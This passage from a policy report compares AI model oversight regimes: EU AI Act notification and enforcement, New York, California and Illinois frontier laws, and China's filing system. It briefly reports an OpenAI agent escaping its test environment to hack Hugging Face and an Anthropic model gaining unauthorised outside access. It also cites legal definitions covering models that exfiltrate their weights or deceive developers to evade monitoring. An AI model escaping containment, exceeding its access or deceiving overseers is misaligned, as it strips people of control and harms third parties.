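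The exclusion makes some sense, because distillation does not always pass on all of a teacher's abilities, and counting the teacher's training compute in full would put many small, cheap models above the threshold. But a student can be very capable for its size. If one came close to the most advanced models while staying under 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would not apply to it, and the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

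### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's test, a company that does this may become the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original developer does more training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the computation to its total.

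For our developer's model, a third of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer publishes the parameters and two companies continue training the model.

The first company trains the model on 5 trillion tokens of medical and legal text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is an eighth of the original computation, so the company does not become a provider. However, its run uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have had to notify if it had used that much computation to train a model from scratch.

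The second company uses 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original was a model with systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one is too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, but its general documentation need only cover the modification.

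If the first company does not know how large the original run was and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and its run is well above that. Whether the same modification exceeds the limit can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed. A developer that keeps its token count secret may be imposing duties on the companies that build on its model.

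At the rental price used earlier, even the first company's run would cost about $8 million, so few modifiers will come near the limit. The Commission accepts this and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A more serious weakness is that some dangerous changes, such as fine-tuning a model to ignore its safeguards, can take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the limit. The limit of one-third of the original computation is only indicative, so the Commission has some room to treat such a modifier as a provider, but the modifier would have little reason to expect it.

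### The safety duties and the Code of Practice

Notification would achieve little if nothing followed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
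- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

The Commission considers it a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model itself copies them out of the company's systems. Openly released models are not exempt from any of the four duties. These duties account for most of what the law costs a developer, which a later section covers.

The Act is vague about how much testing or security is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing its general approach to assessing and limiting risk, then gives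 the AI Office a Model Report showing how it applied the framework to a particular model.

The Code's eighth safety commitment shows how a broad duty becomes paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Its framework must describe who holds each one. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk. An official can easily check that the framework assigns all four responsibilities, but will find it much harder to tell from a document whether the person who owns a risk could stop a release.

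If a provider signs the Code, the Commission will focus on whether the provider keeps to it, and may reduce a fine to reflect commitments the provider has carried out. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the law by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed. In August 2025 it named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

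Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Some of the Code's measures are more specific than anything in the Act, but the Code would be of little use without that detail. Meta still had to comply with the Act.

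### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties in the first year they applied. It now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require access for that purpose, order a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, which is 30% of a year's sales.

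The power to withdraw a model makes the scheme considerably tougher than a notification duty alone. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Unlike licensing, the scheme still lets a provider train and release a model without approval, and the Commission has to intervene afterwards.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with providers about how they assess and limit risk. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties.

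Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers received no request because they were already in close contact with officials. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer.

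Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave these questions some urgency. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen has spoken publicly about the requests without naming the recipients. No fine or recall seems to have been publicly announced up to early December.

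Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, which could give it earlier warning.

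The AI Office has few people to act on such warnings. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 or 40 models have passed the threshold, that is about one person per model. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

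### Does the Act reach models in testing?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over incidents during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a developer could test a dangerous model for months without having to meet any of the four safety duties.

The Commission, by contrast, considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and that the safety duties apply from then on. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it refers to measures along "the entire model lifecycle". The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company relies on the model for a process essential to a service it sells. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle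 the question.

The duty to notify before training has a firmer basis, because Article 52 itself requires notice once a provider knows that a model *will* meet the threshold. If the lawyers are right about testing, the Commission would still learn that a large run was coming, but it could not require safety measures until the model was released. A developer that never intended to offer the model in the EU might not even have to give notice.

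## New York's developer filing, compared with California and Illinois

New York will keep a register of companies, whereas the EU requires notification for each model. From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

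New York's filing requirement is part of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The model in the earlier examples qualifies only because New York counts reinforcement learning, which took it just over the threshold. A start-up could raise $2 billion, spend much of it on a larger run and still not have to file, because investment does not count as revenue.

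New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments introduced the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### What the register contains

The disclosure statement must give:

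- the developer's name and every name it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more, so it will often contain just the parent company, or nobody. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A private company that keeps taking on large investors may therefore have to refile much more often.

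The filing does not describe any training run. If our developer files in January, it can begin its March run without telling New York anything about the run's size, purpose or date. If each run takes two to four months, the developer could complete six to twelve runs in succession before its first renewal.

The office that runs the register must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will show a little about computation, because a company has to file only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Such a model also exceeds the EU's lower threshold, so EU officials could check whether each company on New York's list has notified them of a model.

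Section 1428 sets up a registration system rather than a licensing one, even though it bans developers from operating without a statement. The Act gives the office no power to refuse a complete and honest statement, or to remove a developer from the register because its models are dangerous.

### The penalty for not filing

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, about 0.07% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. The developer must also pay its share of the regulator's costs, so it does not save that money by staying off the register.

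The Act's other penalties are larger than the $1,000 daily fine. The state's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

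The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts a disclosure statement among the required documents. That reading is plausible because section 1428 adds the daily fine to any other penalty under the Act. If it is right, a developer that did not file for a year could owe up to $1.365 million plus its share of the costs. Either amount would be small for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine up to $300 million. A company of that size is more likely to file to avoid the embarrassment of being missing from a public list than to avoid the fine.

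The Act also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. However, the Attorney General's penalties apply only to large developers, so the Act has no fine for a smaller developer that conceals an incident.

### Charging developers for their own supervision

New York will divide the whole cost of administering the Act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not define a share. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet the same size tests in California. Suppose eight register in New York, the office costs $4 million a year and the companies' combined revenue is $1 trillion. Equal shares would be $500,000 each, more than a year of daily fines. If the office instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million in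 revenue would pay $2,000.

The charge spares taxpayers and lets the office hire people without competing for money in the state budget. Each registered company also has a reason to report an unregistered competitor, since one more payer would reduce everyone else's share. The Act sets no ceiling on the charge, which is a drawback for developers. They must pay whatever the office spends on administering the law, and the office can add to its own work by adopting new rules.

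### Reports on internal use and on incidents

Officials will learn more from the reports developers must send under other parts of the Act. Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts, a large frontier developer must send a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain crimes committed by the model without real human oversight, or a model that evades control.

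Our developer finishes training in May and releases its model in the autumn. If its engineers use the model over the summer, New York's office may first learn of it from a quarterly summary, months after training ended. Under the EU's rules, the Commission would have known in February. The summary could be more useful than the Commission's short notice, since it would draw on experience with a working model, but it would cover only the assessments the developer has carried out. A developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and breaking the framework is a violation, so the developer can't skip an assessment it has promised, but it can choose to promise very little.

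Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
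- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This definition is narrow. Nobody seems to have been hurt in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026, so the companies would have had to report them only if the model's conduct met the fourth description. Theft of a model's parameters alone would not count, although it does in the EU. New York lets members of the public report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

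### The new office

Hochul announced the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It sits within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

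New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. There seems to be no public count of later hires. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

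A small staff can keep a list of eight companies but will have more trouble judging quarterly risk assessments, which requires understanding both the models and the dangers. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

The office does not seem to have proposed any regulations by early December, but it has wide powers to do so. It can add reporting requirements that it thinks will help safety and transparency, and a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" as well as the items listed in the Act. On a natural reading, New York could start asking developers about planned training runs without new legislation. A developer might challenge that in court, but the register could become much more informative.

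### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's amendments copied much of it, including both size thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. It must also send incident reports and quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. California does not charge developers for the regulator's costs. It also requires no company filing, so it has no official list of the companies it supervises. Anyone can see which developers have published a framework, but a company that has not may be breaking the law or may fall below the thresholds.

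Illinois adopted a register similar to New York's and added a role for auditors. Its SB 315 passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires almost the same disclosure statement as New York's, but developers must renew it every year and file it with the state's emergency management agency.

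| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Developers pay regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Quarterly summaries on internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
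| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

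An outside auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework in practice and whether the people responsible have real authority. But the auditor measures the developer against the law's list of topics and the developer's own promises. Illinois sets no level of acceptable risk, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### The dispute over a patchwork of state laws

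The Trump administration opposes laws like these. In December 2025 the president signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's argument, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, is that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, included the RAISE Act in a list of ten kinds of bad state AI law and warned of "mountains of paperwork". Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the number of AI bills before state legislatures this year at more than 1,500.

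Much of this argument does not apply to the three frontier laws. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the large-developer duties, and most of the 1,500 bills concern other uses of AI. R Street's list, for example, includes a ban on AI in mental health care and rules on who owns a model's output.

Supporters reply that the states deliberately aligned their texts. Hochul described New York's law as "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state laws in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster found that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write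 each document once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

The duplication that remains is mostly in delivery. A developer active in all three states would send 12 quarterly summaries a year, though four documents would probably do. It would report a single incident to four offices, because Illinois wants one copy for its agency and another for its Attorney General. It would also pay two regulators to read much the same material. This is wasteful, but it is a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. (A later section estimates the total costs.)

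A company that reports everywhere within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, so the deadline seems a weak example for Wiley Rein's argument that New York has created another distinct standard. Illinois's audit is a real difference, because nothing a developer does for the other two states would satisfy it.

The three states' laws could also become less alike. New York's office can add duties by regulation, and California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in its state's law every year, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). If California raised its threshold and New York didn't, a developer would need two lists of the models it had to report on. The three Attorneys General may also interpret the same wording differently, and each could seek up to $1 million for the same unreported incident.

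Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that the states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then spot a developer that told two states different things. Developers would still have to send each state its own copy of a report, because each state's law requires it.

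New York's office may also let developers meet its incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one. When Davis Polk, another law firm, reviewed the Act in 2026, no such federal rule existed. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole Act, but only if that law also required equivalent outside audits. A federal law modelled on New York's would not meet that condition, so developers would keep all their duties in Illinois unless Congress overrode the state laws. Some federal proposals would override them and others would not.

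## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

China's filing system covers individual services, whereas New York and Illinois register companies and the EU requires notice of individual models. Most chatbots and image generators need an accepted filing before the public may use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, runs the system and had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026.

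### Two filings and their trigger

The older filing dates from March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that it can influence what many people think or do. In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the duty to "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates text, voices, images or virtual characters. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that both the companies supplying the technology and those offering the service must file. Baidu therefore has two entries for its Ernie model, one for the consumer app and one for products it sells to businesses.

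The newer filing is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires providers with the same influence over opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the existing algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC built a separate and much stricter procedure for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement, in which the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial office.

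The rules don't define influence over opinion. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that officials apply the duty to all AI services open to the public, including foreign ones. The size of the training run doesn't matter. The Interim Measures exempt research and any other use that does not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so the developer from the earlier examples would have nothing to file when its run began in March or while its engineers used the model internally over the summer.

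On the other hand, a company that adapts someone else's model for a public chatbot using little computation may need a full filing. Of Beijing's 201 filed models at the time, 109 were fine-tuned versions of models already on file, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*. Few of those companies would likely have to notify the EU, because fine-tuning rarely uses enough computation to meet the EU's test for companies that modify models.

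### From the company to the regulator

Suppose our developer is based in Beijing and wants to release its model to the public in the autumn. It first completes the algorithm filing online. It submits its business licence and a signed promise to comply, and identifies its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm. It also describes the product, its users, the data sources and the model's design, and fills in a security self-assessment on a CAC template. The CAC has seven templates for different types of algorithm, including one for software that schedules work or deliveries.

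For the generative AI filing, the developer adds a longer self-assessment, its service agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that officials can use to test the model before release.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account of what happens next. The pseudonymous article, by Bit Wise, is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Officials try out the model and tell the company what they dislike. The company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward the papers to the central CAC. Some had heard that the CAC hires outside testers. The CAC has not published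 its test questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the content of the model's answers to matter most.

If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to its next public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in the product.

### The questions and the pass marks

Companies have had a national standard to prepare against since November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some of the companies tested against the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek.

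The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The second has nine kinds of discrimination, the third has five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and the fourth has seven harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The fifth has two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which concern sensitive uses such as medical advice.

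A company needs at least 2,000 questions to test what its model generates. At least 50 must address each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 each of the other 14:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130 questions

The company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. For the model to pass, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes offending text, so a good filter can't help a bad model pass. But a model could give prohibited answers to 200 of the 2,000 questions and still pass, so the filter may still have many answers to block. The filter's keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it every week.

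There are another 500 questions the model must refuse to answer and a further 500 it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. A company therefore can't make its model safe by having it decline every political question.

The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must filter all data before training on it. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

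Since the company writes its own questions, it can tune the model to answer them, but officials can use the test accounts to ask questions the company has not seen. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and CSET wonders how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies change their models so quickly.

Some evidence supports that second doubt. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records only one changed generative AI filing in two months, among more than 1,100 services. Companies surely updated far more models. Most updates seem to rely on the company's own reassessment, which the standard requires after any important change.

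### The lighter registration, and how many services the state can process

A company that only calls a filed model, for example through a programming interface, registers its application with the local office of the CAC instead of making the full filing. Pi and colleagues describe this as a streamlined record-keeping process, without prior approval of the substance. It resembles what the American proposals called registration.

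The CAC regularly publishes running totals for both procedures. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year, and subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. The 2026 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's notice of 20 November.

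| Date | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 full filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October it accepted 66 a month, along with 112 lighter registrations.

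This much testing may not need many people. If an official spends one minute on each of 2,000 answers, one round of tests takes 33 hours. At 66 applications a month, one round for each would take about 2,200 hours a month, or the work of 14 full-time staff. Three rounds for each would take about 40 staff. The provinces can share this work, and Beijing alone accounted for more than a quarter of all filings in February 2026.

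The Chinese figures show that a state can check the answers of hundreds of chatbots a year. Judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is much harder and can take specialists weeks. The figures are little evidence that a government could do this at the same pace. But a registry of the largest training runs would have fewer entries. The US government expected its draft rule to cover at most 15 companies.

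The totals also leave out unsuccessful and pending applications. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the filing. Some of the rest never applied, since research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may not have wanted to release them.

### Cost and delay

There seems to be no official estimate of what a filing costs a company. Under the standard, checking 3,000 answers and 4,000 items of training data by hand for a text model would take one person about 117 hours, or three weeks, at a minute each. Repeated rounds, lawyers and fine-tuning would add to the cost, as would updating the question banks, which the company has to do every month. Still, a company that can afford to train its own model can afford this. Some local governments pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan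 (roughly $140,000) per registered algorithm, which might well exceed the cost of the paperwork.

Delay is more expensive. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If our developer applied at the start of July, it could expect to launch in early September. It could keep using its chips for training in the meantime, because the filing delays only the release. But if a newer model will replace this one within a year, a two-month delay takes up at least a sixth of the time it could be earning money.

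The two-month average can only include companies that have finished the process. Bit Wise was told that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, and that some may keep doing so for a long time. A company can avoid the wait by selling only to businesses or by launching abroad first, though some officials seem to apply the filing requirement to business products too.

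Apple has waited much longer than two months. In July 2026 the technology site Engadget reported that Apple's AI features had won clearance, with Alibaba and Baidu as the expected partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The features were still unavailable in mainland China in mid-October, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple probably spent some of that time finding Chinese partners, so the filing process probably doesn't account for the whole delay.

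### When filing becomes approval

The 2022 rules require a company to file its algorithm within ten working days after it starts a service, and the Interim Measures refer back to those rules. On paper, this is a registration duty, but scholars have disagreed about whether China licenses generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

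For the full filing, the evidence favours Sheehan. According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public in September 2023 only after its filing and official approval. A company that launches without a filing number risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores refuse new apps that lack one. State-run media also use the word "approved", as in the China Daily headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

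**The full filing is therefore a licence to release a model to the public, not to train one.** Zhang's description is a much better fit for the lighter registration, which now covers 955 applications.

American critics of AI regulation treat this history as a warning. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a light registry turned into a licensing regime once officials began to withhold approval, and that the same could happen to US government review of models before release. Loesel is right that China ended up with a licensing regime, but omits that officials created it by adding a second procedure and making it strict, while the original algorithm filing is still largely a formality.

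The CAC added in-person consultations and testing to the filing process without new legislation, which is hardly reassuring. Pi and colleagues note that these steps have no explicit legal basis. The CAC could require them because a service needed a filing number to operate and no rule obliged officials to issue one for a complete and honest filing. A legislature that wants to keep a registry from becoming an approval system could require officials to issue a number for every such filing by a deadline. New York's law comes fairly close, since its office cannot reject a complete and honest filing.

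### Content control and regulatory capacity

Strong evidence suggests that the system exists mainly to control content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of all three sets of rules behind the filings. The standard lists political offences first among its risks and requires more keywords for them than for discrimination. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological weapons or a model that evades human control. "Endangering national security" might cover help with biological weapons, but a company could meet the minimum for that heading with 50 questions about territorial disputes.

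The recommendation rules also limit price discrimination and protect workers when an algorithm sets their shifts, and the standard protects personal data and children.

Pi and colleagues argue that the system builds regulatory capacity. They call it "regulatory scaffolding", to which officials can attach new duties without creating a new system each time. The CAC began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, counted its work among the earliest experiments in regulating AI. The CAC then added generated media, chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and, in 2026, services that imitate human companions. Each time, it already had a portal, forms and staff who knew the companies.

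The filing system also records which organisations make which algorithms. By November 2025 the algorithm register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, about three-quarters of which had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33. Outsiders can also use the public part of the filings. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled them to assess how competitive the country's AI industry is.

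DeepSeek shows the limits of such a record. It has only two entries in the register, the first from June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. Public entries give little more than a name, a category and a purpose, so a reader could not have learned from them that this company mattered more than thousands of others. A figure for training computation might have helped. Officials see far more than the public does, but the documents that Pi and colleagues list don't include that figure either.

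The two cases are compatible, because officials can build real skill while censoring chatbots. Some of that skill would transfer to supervising dangerous models, particularly the habit of getting access before release. Being able to recognise forbidden political answers would not help much with a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

### What a general AI law could change

A comprehensive AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but China had not enacted one when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in October. For now, the filings depend on CAC rules, which rank below national laws. A law could give the pre-release tests the explicit basis they lack, set a time limit for decisions and let companies contest a refusal, but it could equally make the veto permanent.

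The law could also extend the system's reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the Chinese rules a score of three for their coverage of models and output, but zero for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Companies also do not have to file for training or internal use. No official draft of the law seems to be public, so it is unclear whether lawmakers intend to close either gap. Unless they add a filing trigger that applies before release, a company could train and use the most capable model in China without filing anything, as long as it did not offer the model to the public.

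## Regulatory sandboxes in Britain and the United States, from finance to AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. More than fifty countries have since opened one for finance, and officials in Britain and some US states have adapted the idea to AI.

### How the financial sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five tests. The proposal must fall within the FCA's remit, be a genuine innovation, benefit consumers and be ready to try out, and the firm must need the sandbox's support. A firm that could easily launch under the ordinary rules would struggle to show that need.

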